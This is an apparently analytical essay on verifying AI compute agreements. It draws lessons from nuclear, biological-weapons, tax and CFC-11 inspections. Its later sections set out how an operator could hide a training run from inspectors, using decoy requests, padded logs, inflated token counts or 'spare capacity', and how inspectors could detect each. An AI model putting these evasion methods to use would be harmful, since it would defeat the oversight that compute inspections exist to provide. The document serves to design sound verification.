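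*Highly Enriched Uranium Production for South African Nuclear Weapons* (Cochran, 1994) estimated a likely range for the pilot plant's production, mostly from figures that the Atomic Energy Corporation had released. The plant had left about 370,600 kilograms of tails in some 600 cylinders, with an average uranium-235 content of 0.456% and a standard error of 0.071 percentage points. The tails therefore contained roughly 1,690 kilograms of uranium-235, give or take 263.

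The corporation said that two standard errors, or 526 kilograms, were more than five times the actual discrepancy. That put the discrepancy below 105 kilograms, and Cochran thought it was probably above 88. He also inferred that South Africa had declared less highly enriched uranium than the balance implied, as one would expect if it had hidden some.

The discrepancy of 105 kilograms of uranium-235 was only 0.4 standard errors, which is no cause for concern by the usual statistics of material accounting, but that much uranium would be enough for almost two bombs of the Hiroshima type. This figure is based on Cochran's estimate that South Africa had produced the equivalent of 735 kilograms of 90% enriched uranium, enough for 12 such bombs.

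More statistics couldn't settle the question, so the inspectors went back to the plant's history. They made four more visits and studied particular periods of operation, including the shutdowns. They also received technical reports on effects such as chemical losses, which were specific to this plant's gas mixture and building materials. The IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) reports that this work substantially reduced the discrepancy, again without giving a figure. The inspectors judged it reasonable to conclude that the balance was consistent. Their separate estimate of how much highly enriched uranium the plant could have made was also consistent with the declared amount.

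That is probably the best outcome anyone could expect from records that old. But the corporation supplied many of the explanations for its own figures. The newer plant's discrepancy was still unresolved in September 1993 because the Agency had given it lower priority.

### The shipping documents

South Africa also withheld one set of records from the inspectors, the shipping documents for natural, depleted and low-enriched uranium it had imported outside international inspection, because it wanted to keep the suppliers' names confidential. The documents would have led the inspectors to custodians abroad, who could have confirmed how much uranium they had sent.

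The missing documents also weakened the electricity comparison. A plant needs less electricity to make bomb material from low-enriched uranium than from natural uranium, because some of the enrichment is already done. If South Africa had secretly fed imported low-enriched uranium into the pilot plant, it could have made more bomb material than its electricity use suggested. The inspectors instead analysed uranium samples, which are harder to falsify than shipping documents, and found no evidence that this had happened. However, inspectors can sample only the uranium they have access to.

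An AI operator might refuse to name its customers for the same reason, and the inspector would then lose its best evidence from outside the site.

### What the uranium had been for

The inspectors reported in September 1992 that they had found no evidence of an incomplete inventory. On 24 March 1993, President F. W. de Klerk announced that South Africa had built nuclear weapons and dismantled them. The country had completed six and made the uranium core of a seventh. Pabian had followed the program for the US Department of Energy for more than 20 years, yet he calls the announcement surprising in *South Africa's Nuclear Weapon Program* (1995).

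The 1992 finding still held after the announcement. De Klerk had ordered the bombs dismantled in February 1990, and the state arms company, Armscor, had melted down the uranium and returned all of it by 6 September 1991. The inspection agreement came into force ten days later, so the uranium from the bombs was on the list. The Agency later audited the transfers and concluded that all the highly enriched uranium had been returned.

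So the records had supported the right quantity of uranium but hadn't shown what it was for. More electricity data wouldn't have helped, because a plant uses the same power to enrich a kilogram of uranium for a bomb as for a research reactor.

In 1992 the inspectors asked to see Vastrap, an air force target range in the Kalahari Desert. Their hosts showed them a corrugated metal building there and described it as a store and workshop. The inspectors took samples and found no evidence of nuclear testing. South Africa had drilled two shafts at Vastrap in the 1970s for an underground test, but had abandoned the site after foreign governments found out.

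The government ordered the program's documents destroyed on 17 March 1993 and finished on the 23rd, one day before de Klerk's announcement, so the inspectors had to rely on interviews, uranium transfer records, brief handwritten lists of dismantled parts, and the logbooks that Armscor had kept while building each weapon. They compared the identification numbers on the surviving components with the logbooks and found them consistent. Nobody had kept records of the natural and depleted uranium used in experiments, because the program had treated it as ordinary metal.

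An operator could hide a training run on an AI cluster by finishing it shortly before the inspector installs the taps and meters. Every record collected from then on could be accurate and consistent with the others.

### North Korea's plutonium

North Korea gave the Agency its own list in May 1992. It declared that in a single operation in 1990 it had separated about 100 grams of plutonium, far too little for a bomb, from the damaged fuel rods of a small reactor at Yongbyon. Plutonium forms inside reactor fuel, and a reprocessing plant separates it chemically, leaving highly radioactive waste.

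To check this account, the inspectors took samples of the plutonium and waste and wiped the insides of the sealed boxes in which workers had handled the purified plutonium. Albright's *North Korean Plutonium Production* (1994) describes three contradictions between the samples and the account.

The first concerned the date. One form of plutonium, plutonium-241, slowly turns into americium-241, and half of it has changed after about 14.3 years. Separation removes the americium that has built up, so the amount in a sample shows how long ago someone purified it. After t years:

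Americium-241 ÷ remaining plutonium-241 ≈ 2^(t/14.3) − 1

Plutonium purified one, two or three years before the measurement would have ratios of about 5%, 10% and 16%. If North Korea had purified plutonium in only one operation, all the samples should have given roughly the same age, but the Agency's results suggested separate operations in 1989, 1990 and 1991.

The second contradiction was between the plutonium and the waste. Plutonium is a mixture of isotopes, and the proportions depend on how long the fuel was in the reactor. Plutonium and waste from the same fuel rods should contain the same mixture, but these didn't. Hans Blix, the Agency's director general, told the UN Security Council that they were "like two gloves which don't match", according to a statement published by the IAEA (1993). The mismatch suggested that the waste came from producing plutonium that hadn't been declared,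 and that producing the declared plutonium had left other waste that the inspectors hadn't seen.

The third was that the fuel appeared to have spent more time in the reactor, or at higher power, than North Korea claimed, which would have produced more plutonium.

North Korea replied that waste from a 1975 experiment had mixed with the newer waste, and that the Agency had misjudged how unevenly a reactor irradiates its fuel. Albright reports that some US and Agency officials thought this could explain a few of the inconsistencies, but not the measurements from the sealed boxes.

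### Evidence without a quantity

The samples showed that North Korea's account of its plutonium was wrong, but not how much was missing from it. The extra plutonium might amount to a few tens of grams if it came from an older research reactor, or could be several kilograms if it came from the reactor at Yongbyon. Albright thought North Korea might have separated as much as 6 to 13 kilograms, enough for one or perhaps two bombs.

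The waste could have shown how much plutonium had been separated, because it is much harder to hide than the plutonium itself. Blix told the Security Council that separating a kilogram of plutonium leaves about 200 cubic meters of waste. The declared 100 grams would have left about 20 cubic meters, while 6 to 13 kilograms would have left 1,200 to 2,600 cubic meters.

Satellite pictures then supplied a record that North Korea couldn't alter. In September 1992, two Agency officials had visited a building near the reprocessing plant and seen a single storey containing military equipment. The United States provided pictures taken during construction that showed a lower storey, which the builders later hid behind banked-up earth. Other pictures showed what looked like a waste site, which North Korea had covered with soil and planted with trees and shrubs.

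North Korea refused to let the inspectors examine either site, saying that both were military. The Agency's board declared it in breach of its inspection agreement on 1 April 1993. According to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), the board did so because the Agency, denied access to the sites and to further information, couldn't verify that no nuclear material had gone into weapons. The board did not find that North Korea had hidden any plutonium.

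A second chance came in 1994, when North Korea unloaded the reactor. The Agency wanted to measure a few hundred fuel rods from known positions, which would have shown whether the original fuel had been there since 1986, as North Korea claimed. North Korea refused and offered samples from the storage pond instead, but measuring those would have been useless because nobody could tell where in the reactor each rod had been. Fischer (1997) writes in *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA* that the hasty unloading made it virtually impossible to reconstruct the fuel's history. At the end of 1995, the Agency still couldn't confirm that the list was complete.

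North Korea could destroy the information needed to interpret the isotopes in a fuel rod, even though it couldn't change the isotopes themselves. Exact replay of AI requests has the same weakness, because it depends on the operator's record of which requests ran together.

### Iraq's bacterial growth media

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council required Iraq to give up its biological weapons and created a special commission, UNSCOM, to check that it did. Iraq claimed that it had done only a little research. According to UNSCOM text reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), that research had resulted in ten basic papers on three bacteria.

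UNSCOM found a contradiction in Iraq's purchases of growth media, the nutrients in which laboratories grow bacteria. A government import agency had bought large quantities in 1988. Iraq admitted the purchase but said the agency had acted for the Ministry of Health, and that hospitals needed the media to diagnose infections. The Middle East Policy Council puts the shipment at 39 tons, packed in drums of 25 to 100 kilograms. Hospital laboratories use only a little at a time, so drums of that size would be a strange choice for them.

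UNSCOM tried to draw up a balance for the media:

Unexplained media = media bought − media used by hospitals − media still in stock

The seller of an import keeps its own record, which the buyer can't alter. The United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (April 1995) reports that UNSCOM had to ask the governments of Iraq's former suppliers for information because Iraq kept changing its account and refused, or was unable, to produce documents. The evidence UNSCOM received from abroad supported the conclusion that Iraq had used at least some of its purchases for weapons.

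But a supplier's record shows only what the buyer received, so Iraq could admit the purchase and lie about the use. *Iraq's Biological Weapons Program* describes how Iraq produced documents to support its claim of medical use, and how UNSCOM proved they were forged. At least two members of the Security Council were pressing to lift trade sanctions in March 1995, but by then the evidence was strong enough to convince them that Iraq was hiding a major program.

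On 1 July 1995, Iraq admitted that it had produced biological agents for offensive use. Down To Earth's *Unveiling the horrors* (1995) reports that Iraq also gave information on where 17 tonnes of growth media were, probably the part of the shipment it hadn't been able to explain. Iraq still denied putting the agents into weapons, and repeated the denial on 4 August in what it called its full, final and complete disclosure.

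Three days later Hussein Kamel, the general who had run many of the weapons programs, fled to Jordan. Iraq then blamed him for the concealment. On 17 August it admitted that it had filled 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads with biological agents, according to a second United Nations *Note by the Secretary-General* (October 1995). The growth media had helped force Iraq to admit that the agents existed, but it admitted to the weapons only after the defection.

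UNSCOM never completed the balance. The United Nations explained in 1999 that neither side of the biological account had a firm basis. Iraq said it had destroyed much of the material itself, without inspectors present, so UNSCOM could not verify how much Iraq had made or destroyed.

### Six missiles that Iraq hadn't destroyed

The October report shows how a false entry for destroyed equipment can balance an account. Iraq had imported 819 Scud missiles, and in April 1995 UNSCOM believed it had accounted for all of them. Iraq claimed to have destroyed 89 missiles on its own in 1991, but later analysis and Iraq's admissions showed that the true number was 83. Iraq had inflated the figure to hide that it was producing its own missile engines.

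The six missiles were less than 1% of the number imported, and the April account had presumably counted them as destroyed. UNSCOM then had to recheck everything Iraq claimed to have destroyed on its own.

For an AI cluster, the nearest equivalent to UNSCOM's import evidence would be a chip manufacturer's sales records. They could reveal that an operator had bought 110,000 chips but declared only 100,000. The operator might answer that the other 10,000 had failed and gone to a recycler. An inspector who accepted this without seeing the broken chips, or at least the recycler's record of their serial numbers, could not tell whether the 10,000 chips were running in a second cluster elsewhere.

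### Ecuador's tax returns

Tax authorities make this kind of comparison far more often than weapons inspectors do, so researchers can study how thousands of people respond to it. A company's customers and business partners report some of their transactions with it, so the authority can check the revenue the company declares. *Dodging the Taxman* (Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal, 2017) examines what happened in Ecuador when the authority told companies it had found a mismatch.

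After companies had filed their corporate tax returns, the authority compared the revenue on each return with the revenue reported by third parties and notified companies whose own figure was too low. Some notices included the third-party figure, while others mentioned only a discrepancy. The researchers treated the notices as a natural experiment and examined how companies amended their returns.

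Companies that amended their returns reported more revenue, and they matched the third-party figure when the notice included it. But they also raised their reported costs by 96 cents for every additional dollar of revenue. Since companies pay this tax on profit, the amendments brought in very little tax. At a tax rate of 25%, an extra $1 million of revenue with $960,000 of extra costs yields $10,000 in tax, compared with $250,000 if costs had stayed the same.

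Some of the extra costs may have been real. A company that hides sales has a reason to hide purchases too, because large purchases with few sales would look suspicious. But the extra costs cancelled nearly all the extra revenue, and the authority found costs much harder to check, which suggests that many companies replaced understated revenue with overstated costs.

An AI operator could do the same. If replay exposed false serving entries, the operator could correct the log and reassign most of the chips to internal use, which is harder to check. The inspector should therefore have the operator commit to figures for every category of work, including internal use and idle chips, before revealing any mismatch. The operator would then need evidence for any later transfer between categories.

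The matching revenue figures also suggest that inspectors should not show an operator the expected electricity use along with the measured use. Companies that knew how much revenue the authority knew about admitted exactly that amount, and an operator that knew the expected electricity use could likewise fit its next explanation to that figure.

### CFC-11 in the atmosphere

Manufacturers once widely used CFC-11, a gas that destroys ozone, to make insulating foam. Under the Montreal Protocol, countries agreed to end its production worldwide by 2010. They report their own production each year, and by 2006 the reported total was close to zero.

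The gas still leaks from old foam, so scientists didn't expect emissions to stop at once, but they did expect them to decline. Monitoring stations in remote places measure the concentration, from which researchers can calculate emissions:

Emissions in a year = change in the amount in the atmosphere + amount destroyed naturally that year

Montzka and colleagues (2018), in *An Unexpected and Persistent Increase in Global Emissions of Ozone-Depleting CFC-11*, found that the atmospheric concentration of CFC-11 fell steadily from 2002 to 2012, then the decline slowed by about half. A simple model suggested that annual emissions had risen by 13,000 tonnes, give or take 5,000, or 25%. A more detailed model indicated that changes in the upper atmosphere might account for as much as half of that increase. The paper concluded that someone was probably producing CFC-11 without reporting it.

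The global average concentration of CFC-11 couldn't show who was emitting it. The first clues were that the difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had grown, and that CFC-11 at the Mauna Loa observatory in Hawaii had begun to rise and fall with other industrial pollutants. These clues pointed to a source in eastern Asia.

*Increase in CFC-11 Emissions from Eastern China Based on Atmospheric Observations* (Rigby et al., 2019) narrowed the search with frequent measurements from Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan. CFC-11 concentrations at these stations rise for a few hours or days when the wind brings air from an industrial region. The researchers used weather models to trace where the air had been, then estimated which pattern of emissions best explained the peaks. They found that emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher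 in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, mainly around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. That was at least 40–60% of the global increase. They found no significant increase elsewhere, but the stations could detect regional emissions from only part of the world.

In 2018 the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, reported that foam companies in several Chinese provinces had admitted to its investigators in person that they used CFC-11. The atmospheric measurements could locate the emissions only to within a region, but the interviews identified businesses that used the gas and showed what they used it for.

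Emissions then fell quickly. *A Decline in Emissions of CFC-11 and Related Chemicals from Eastern China* (Park and colleagues, 2021) estimated that the region emitted about 5,000 tonnes in 2019, about 10,000 fewer than its yearly average in 2014–2017. Global emissions also returned to roughly their level before the increase. The paper suggests that the prompt reports, followed by action from China's government and industry, may have prevented a substantial delay in the ozone layer's recovery. It also estimates that the region still held up to 112,000 tonnes more CFC-11 than before 2013, probably in foam, which will leak it for years.

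The producers couldn't refuse access to the atmospheric record, because the gas had left their premises and mixed into air that anyone could sample. Nuclear inspectors in the other cases had no such advantage. An AI cluster gives off heat, but nothing comparable that would show it was training a model.

The search for the source offers a model for an inspector with many clusters to watch. A measurement of the total can show that something is wrong, and measurements closer to the source can then narrow down where. In a data center, the inspector could start with the meter on the incoming power line and, if the residual were too large, compare the meters on each row of servers.

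### Comparing the cases

A mismatch between records started the inquiry in some of these cases, but it rarely proved a violation without further evidence.

| Case | What started the inquiry | What settled whether there was a violation | What the suspected party couldn't edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | A routine request to check a new declaration | No violation found; the government disclosed the past weapons program itself | Isotopes in the uranium samples |
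| North Korea | Isotopes that contradicted the declared history | Refusal of access | The same isotopes, and foreign satellite pictures |
| Iraq | Long-standing suspicion, sharpened by the growth media | Iraq's admissions | Foreign suppliers' records |
| Ecuador | Revenue reported by third parties | Mostly left open, since amended returns are not proof of fraud | Third parties' reports, once filed |
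| CFC-11 | A slower decline in the atmosphere | Regional measurements, supported by investigations on the ground | The concentration in the air |

South Africa is the only one of these cases in which the records passed the comparison. The Agency's members had asked the inspectors whether any uranium was missing, and the inspectors' answer appears to have been correct, so it would be a mistake to read the case as a failure of the method.

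North Korea's case shows the value of a right of access. Inspectors could identify from the laboratory results what they needed to see next, but North Korea could still prevent them from seeing it. Its refusal became the legal violation because the agreement obliged it to cooperate. Without a similar duty in an AI agreement, an operator could decline to answer questions about a discrepancy, leaving the inspector with only a suspicion.

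Iraq admitted only what it could no longer plausibly deny, and the companies in Ecuador seem to have done the same. An operator that confesses to one undeclared training run may be trying to end the investigation before the inspector finds another. After such a confession, the inspector should test the rest of the account again, starting with the entries that had seemed too minor to check.

The records that the suspected party couldn't edit ranged from physical traces to business documents abroad and reports that third parties had to file by law. They were useful because someone else had made or kept them, or because physical processes had produced them. Luckin and Wirecard, by contrast, misled their auditors with falsified bank records. But the suspected party often controlled the information needed to interpret the records. South Africa withheld the names of its suppliers, North Korea mixed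 up its fuel rods, and Iraq destroyed equipment without witnesses.

The false or uncertain figures also tended to be in the parts of the account that nobody measured well. South Africa's largest uncertainty was in the tails, Iraq used a count of destroyed missiles to hide its engine production, and companies in Ecuador misreported their costs. In an AI cluster, the equivalents are cached tokens, internal use, failed jobs and idle chips. An inspector with a limited budget might learn more by measuring one of these better than by making the customer token count even more precise.

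These cases can't show how often comparing records works, because researchers can study only concealments that were discovered or disclosed. A successful concealment would look like an ordinary inspection in which every record agreed. South Africa's nuclear weapons program would have looked much like this if de Klerk had not disclosed it.

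## How many records a cheater must forge

To judge how hard it would be to cheat, it is more useful to count the outside custodians who would have to lie and the separate kinds of event the operator would have to fake than to count forged documents. An operator that sends out false invoices for a year may forge twelve documents or twelve thousand, depending on how many customers it claims to have, but the same software can produce them all from one false log.

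Nearly every record an inspector can collect comes from one of four kinds of event: requests, computing, files written to storage, or payments. An operator that can fake a request can therefore make most of that request's records agree without altering them.

### Four false accounts

The operator of the imaginary cluster could give any of four false accounts of its 100,000 chips. In three of them it invents serving worth 30,000 chips:

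- **Padding alone:** the operator sends filler traffic, and no model runs.
- **Inflated token counts:** the log lists more tokens than the model processed.
- **Decoy requests:** a model really answers prompts that the operator invented.

In the fourth account, all the declared serving is genuine, but the operator trains a model on 30,000 chips that it describes as spare capacity.

The table classifies each record under each account. *Forged* means the operator has to falsify the record or stage what it measures. *True* means the record is accurate and fits the account. *Explained* means the record is accurate but doesn't fit the account, so the operator needs an excuse.

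| Record | Padding alone | Inflated token counts | Decoy requests | Training in spare capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary traffic | Forged | Explained | True | True |
| Readable originals | Forged | Forged | True | True |
| Token log | Forged | Forged | True, except for the customer's name | True |
| Chip counters and internal traffic | Forged | Forged | True | Explained |
| Power meters | Explained | Explained | True | Explained |
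| Storage log | Explained | Explained | True | Explained |
| Invoices and payments | Explained | Explained | Explained | True |
| Customers' usage records | Explained | Forged | Explained | True |

An operator that relies on padding also has to forge the originals, the log and the chip readings if the inspector asks for them. It keeps all of these itself, so no outsider has to lie, and it can attribute the missing payments to free users. Inflating token counts is riskier because customers who counted their own tokens would contradict the log, though the operator could avoid this by inflating only the counts for free accounts. In both cases the main obstacle is replay, because the forged originals have to match what the declared model would produce.

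Decoy requests and training in spare capacity require almost no forged records. With decoys, the operator invents the customers, but the traffic, the answers and the energy use are real. To train in spare capacity, the operator makes one false statement about 30,000 chips and leaves every other record alone. If the inspector finds those chips busy, the operator can say they were running tests or internal research.

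The decoy column covers only the decoys. Chips can't train at full speed while they answer invented prompts, so the operator still needs other chips for the hidden training run and an excuse for using them.

### What decoy requests cost

Suppose the operator of a 100,000-chip cluster declares that it is 70% utilised, but its real customers need only 40,000 chips. The operator could secretly train on the other 60,000, but it would then have to explain why more than half of an expensive cluster seemed idle. If it runs decoys on 30,000 of those chips, the declared 70% looks right and it has to explain only 30,000 seemingly idle chips, but it also halves the number of chips available for hidden training.

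At the $2 per chip-hour that DeepSeek assumed for its own costs, time on those 30,000 chips is worth $1.44 million a day, or about $526 million a year. At 2,000 tokens a second each, the chips would generate about ten billion 500-token answers a day. The operator would need a prompt for each answer, and the prompts would have to vary enough that a search for duplicates wouldn't expose them.

Decoys may take less computing time than this. Nobody is waiting for the answers, so the operator can process them in large, efficient batches. If the inspector assumes decoys run at the slower rate of ordinary requests, the operator gains the difference in computing time.

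The estimate also assumes that the answers are worthless. An operator that uses them as training data or for reinforcement learning recovers some of what it spent. The decoys are then part of the hidden work, and of the records in the table, only the one of genuine customers could show this.

### Training in spare capacity

Now suppose that all the declared serving is genuine and occupies 70,000 chips. The operator again declares 70% utilisation, but trains on the other 30,000 chips without running any decoys. At 40% of peak speed, the rate assumed earlier, those 30,000 chips would complete about 10^24 operations a day, so a training run of 10^26 operations would take about three months.

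The inspector could catch this by measuring utilisation, for example with its own power meter on each row of servers, instead of accepting the operator's figure. If the meters show that nearly every chip is busy, the declared work leaves 30,000 chips unexplained. The table compares this operator with the one that uses decoys, assuming that the inspector tolerates a 5% residual and that decoys take as much chip time as the inspector credits them with.

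| Chips | Training in spare capacity | Decoy requests |
|---|---|---|
| Serving genuine customers | 70,000 | 40,000 |
| Answering decoys | 0 | 30,000 |
| Training, if the inspector accepts the declared 70% | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| Training that stays within the tolerance, if the inspector measures utilisation | 5,000 | 5,000 |

With 5,000 chips, the same run would take about 19 months. Measuring utilisation has the same effect on both operators, because the decoys account for only the chips that run them.

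The operator with 70,000 genuine serving chips could respond to the measurement by declaring more serving and inventing decoys to support it. Suppose each decoy takes a fraction k of the chip time that the inspector credits it with. To bring the residual down to 5,000 chips, the operator needs decoys credited with 25,000 chips. They actually occupy 25,000 × k, which leaves:

Hidden training = 30,000 − 25,000 × k chips

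The operator can train on 5,000 chips if k is 1, the same number as without decoys, and on 17,500 if k is 0.5. Decoys therefore help an operator pass a utilisation check only if the inspector's conversion rates are too generous.

The inspector must also be clear about what "70% utilised" means. Kimpson and colleagues measure utilisation as a share of the operations the chips could perform. If the declared work took up 70% of those, hidden work couldn't exceed 30% in the same number format, or 60% in an 8-bit format that is twice as fast.

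In the imaginary cluster, however, 70% is the share of chips that are busy. Chips that are busy with serving perform far fewer operations than they could, so the operator might fit some training onto them. A meter that shows only which chips are busy would not detect this training.

### The chance that every check misses

Suppose an inspector has four checks, and each detects half of all violations. If the checks fail independently, the chance that all four miss a given violation is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 6.25%.

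Checks can also fail together. Let c be the probability of a shared failure that defeats them all, and let m₁ to mₙ be the miss rates of the individual checks when no shared failure occurs. With probability c, every check misses. With probability 1 − c, the checks fail independently, so their miss rates multiply. Adding the two cases gives:

Chance that every check misses = c + (1 − c) × m₁ × m₂ × … × mₙ

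If a shared failure happens 20% of the time, the four checks miss 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.0625, or 25%, of violations. These numbers are illustrative, since none of the studies described so far measured how often such checks fail together. The table uses the same 50% miss rate for each check.

| Number of checks | No shared failure | 5% shared failure | 20% shared failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 52.5% | 60% |
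| 2 | 25% | 28.8% | 40% |
| 4 | 6.3% | 10.9% | 25% |
| 8 | 0.4% | 5.4% | 20.3% |

The inspector cannot bring the result below c by adding checks. With four checks in place, reducing the shared failure from 20% to 5% helps much more than adding another four.

The results also depend on how the miss rate is defined. In the table's last column, a single check misses 60% of violations overall, because it also fails in the shared cases. If the inspector had measured an overall miss rate of 50%, the rate without a shared failure would be 37.5%, and four checks would miss about 22% of violations.

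Several things could defeat many checks at once. The operator might finish training before the inspector installs any instruments, or learn the inspection schedule and pause the run. All the inspector's devices might contain the same sabotaged chip. Cankaya and colleagues cite a survey that concluded that no single way of vetting a chip's design and manufacture gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary.

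Repeating the same check is a poor substitute for adding a different one. In simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, the best disguise hid up to 13% of training runs for a whole day. If each of the day's 288 five-minute windows had offered an independent 27% chance of detection, practically none would have stayed hidden. Evidently, a disguise that works in one window is likely to work in the next.

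The calculation also treats the violation as random, whereas a cheater chooses it. Baker and colleagues point out that a cheater would target the part of the system least likely to detect the violation, so the weakest part determines the overall chance of detection. (They also note that small violations in several places could add up.) An average detection rate of 50% could mean that the inspector nearly always catches padding and hardly ever catches training in spare capacity. The inspector should therefore calculate the chance of a miss separately for each false account.

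### False alarms and correlated errors

Every additional check is another chance to accuse an honest operator. If each check has a 5% false-alarm rate and the errors are independent, four checks have an 18.5% chance (1 − 0.95⁴) of raising at least one false alarm, and ten checks have a 40% chance. An inspector who ran four checks every month would wrongly suspect an honest operator about twice a year.

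Combining the checks into one joint test works better than raising the alarm threshold on each check, which would miss more violations. The inspector divides each residual by its standard error and adds up the resulting scores. Four slightly high scores can then trigger an alarm even if none would alone.

The threshold for the total depends on whether the errors are correlated, meaning they tend to rise and fall together. They often will be, because the inspector calculates several residuals from the same token log and conversion rates. For example, if the inspector underestimates how much computing long prompts need, both the energy residual and the chip-hour residual will be too high, so an alarm from one wouldn't confirm an alarm from the other.

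If each pair of scores has correlation ρ, the standard error of the total of n scores is:

√(n + n × (n − 1) × ρ)

This is 2 for four independent scores but about 3.2 if the scores have a correlation of 0.5, so correlated scores need a higher alarm threshold. The table assumes errors that follow a bell curve and a violation that each check would detect half the time at a 5% false-alarm rate.

| Method | False alarms | Violations detected |
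|---|---|---|
| Alarm if any of four independent checks exceeds its usual threshold | 18.5% | 94% |
| The same, with a 1.25% false-alarm rate for each check | 4.9% | 72% |
| Joint test, independent errors | 5% | 95% |
| Joint test, correlation of 0.5 taken into account | 5% | 67% |
| Joint test, correlation of 0.5 ignored | 15% | 85% |

An inspector who ignores the correlation between the four checks gets three times as many false alarms as intended. If the inspector allows for it, they detect fewer violations than they would if the checks were independent, because correlated checks partly repeat the same information.

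Real checks will differ in accuracy and in how correlated their errors are. The inspector can describe the errors in a covariance matrix, which lists the size of each error and how strongly each pair varies together. The best weights for the residuals are proportional to the matrix's inverse times the pattern of residuals the suspected violation would produce. With these weights, two checks with nearly the same error count for little more than one.

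The inspector can estimate these correlations while the operator is known to be honest. The shared failure rate c is harder to estimate, because a shared failure has no visible effect until somebody cheats. To measure it, the inspector would have to hire people to try to defeat all the checks together. Baker and colleagues list such exercises as work still to be done.

### After an alarm

Most alarms may well be false even if the joint test is good. Suppose one operator in 100 cheats, and the test detects 95% of cheaters but wrongly flags 5% of honest operators. Out of 10,000 operators, it would flag 95 cheaters and 495 honest ones, so only about one alarm in six would be justified. The inspector should therefore start with the cheapest and least intrusive steps.

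1. **Ask for an innocent explanation.** The operator first commits to figures for every category of work, so that it can't simply move the discrepancy elsewhere, as many companies in Ecuador seem to have done. Its explanation should also include something the inspector can check, such as repair records for broken chips. Baker and colleagues cite studies of arms control that recommend a permanent commission of experts from both sides to settle such questions.
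2. **Replay more of the log.** The inspector draws extra entries from the hours and chips in question. This is expensive for the operator too, which gives it a reason to keep its records in order.
3. **Ask customers for confirmation.** The inspector contacts the customers behind those entries, using addresses it found itself, and compares their usage with the log.
4. **Go to the site.** The inspector checks the chips, the cables and the power supply directly. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often replace technical methods that aren't ready yet. Of the eight proposals for AI agreements compared in *How to Catch a GPU*, six include challenge inspections, in which inspectors visit a site because they suspect something.

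A step is useful only if its result depends on whether the operator is cheating. If the operator says the unexplained chips are spare, replay and customer confirmation will succeed whether or not that is true, because the declared serving is genuine. The inspector should not be reassured by those results and should go straight to the site.

Spare capacity is also easy to test there, because the operator can switch it off without interrupting any customer. On the earlier figures, switching off the 30,000 chips should cut the cluster's power by about 7 megawatts if they are idle, or by about 30 megawatts if they are training, in which case the hidden run will also stop. *How to Catch a GPU* describes a more permanent version, in which the operator powers off any hardware that inspectors can't verify and the inspectors continuously check that it stays off. An honest operator would then lose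 its reserve for busy hours, so the rules would have to let it switch chips back on after giving notice.

Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could define the operator's refusal to cooperate as a violation of procedure, and that inspectors could presume it indicates a real violation, as in nuclear inspection. If the operator cooperates but doubts remain, the compliance tests could reveal more detail than usual. People could then examine the operator's declarations, starting with its own employees and, if necessary, ending with inspectors reading its code. Reading the code gives up the confidentiality that most of the other checks try to protect.

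Some cases will remain unresolved. Baker and colleagues suggest that the parties could still impose part of a penalty, or impose it with some probability. Otherwise, an operator could commit a large violation as a series of small ones, each too ambiguous to punish.

### A company and a state compared

A private company acting alone controls only its own records, but a state may also control most of the other record keepers. Records that are independent of a company may therefore not be independent of the state.

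| Custodian | Private company acting alone | State that controls the utility, banks and customers |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Controlled | Controlled |
| Utility | Has to be bribed or deceived | Controlled |
| Domestic banks | Have to be deceived, for example with circular payments | Controlled |
| Domestic customers | Only affiliates and invented customers will lie | Can be ordered to confirm false purchases |
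| Foreign customers and banks | Mostly independent | Mostly independent |
| Inspector | Independent, unless the company tampers with the instruments | Independent, but the state has more ways to tamper |

The company has to contend with five custodians besides itself, and the state with only two. The state's advantage helps most with decoy requests and inflated counts, because the state can supply customers to confirm them. It helps much less with training in spare capacity, because a company can already do that without outside help, and a state needs to control the utility only if the inspector has no meter of its own.

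A state may also influence the chip manufacturer. Baker and colleagues note that a manufacturer could collude with an operator from the same country. If the manufacturer understated its chips' speed, inspectors would underestimate the cluster's capacity, and the hidden capacity would not appear in any record. Inspectors could guard against this by comparing the chips with others whose speed they know, or by opening some up and scanning their circuits.

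Any cheater risks being reported by its own staff, but the risk is larger for a company. The paper on OpenAI's GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, according to Baker and colleagues, and the one on Google's first Gemini models lists 1,254. Suppose 287 people knew about a hidden run and each had a 1% chance of reporting it. If they decided independently, the chance that at least one would report it is 94%. With 50 people, it is 39%. A state could keep the group small, vet its members and watch them. It could also frighten all of them into silence at once, in which case their decisions would not be independent.

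Baker and colleagues propose that the operator regularly send relevant employees to a building the inspector controls, so that a visit wouldn't mark anyone as an informer. Those employees would have to include people who know about the false records. The visits might help even against a state, but as AI systems do more of the engineering, fewer people will need to know about the cheating. Baker and colleagues expect financial documents to be harder to forge where staff can safely report it, although they don't estimate how much harder.

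### Does consistent forgery become too hard?

Having to forge more records arguably makes cheating harder. An honest operator's records agree without extra work because the same events produced them all, while a forger has to make them agree. Eight records can be compared in 28 pairs, and a change that makes one pair agree may make another disagree. If the forger adds tokens to the log, for example, it needs more network traffic to match. It then has to supply prompts and answers for that traffic, and every answer has to pass replay. If it must commit to its records every hour, it has little time to do this and can't correct mistakes later.

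The instruments also set physical limits on forgery. An operator can edit a chip counter but not the electricity reading that an inspector's meter has already recorded. It also can't hide much forgery from its own employees. Baker and colleagues argue that checks based on people and checks based on technology strengthen each other, because defeating a technical check usually takes several people, any of whom might talk.

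This argument works well against padding and inflated counts, but it assumes that a cheater has to repair the records one at a time. A cheater may instead change the explanation that the records are supposed to fit.

Suppose the inspector finds the 30,000 spare chips in use, and the operator replies that they were running internal research agents. This one explanation accounts for the electricity, the busy chips, the files written to storage, the lack of boundary traffic, and the missing invoices and customers. The operator hasn't altered any of these records, and the 28 comparisons no longer reveal a contradiction.

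Power readings are especially open to such explanations because the energy used per operation varies so much, as Kimpson and colleagues found. Similarly, South Africa's records showed the correct quantity of uranium but not its purpose.

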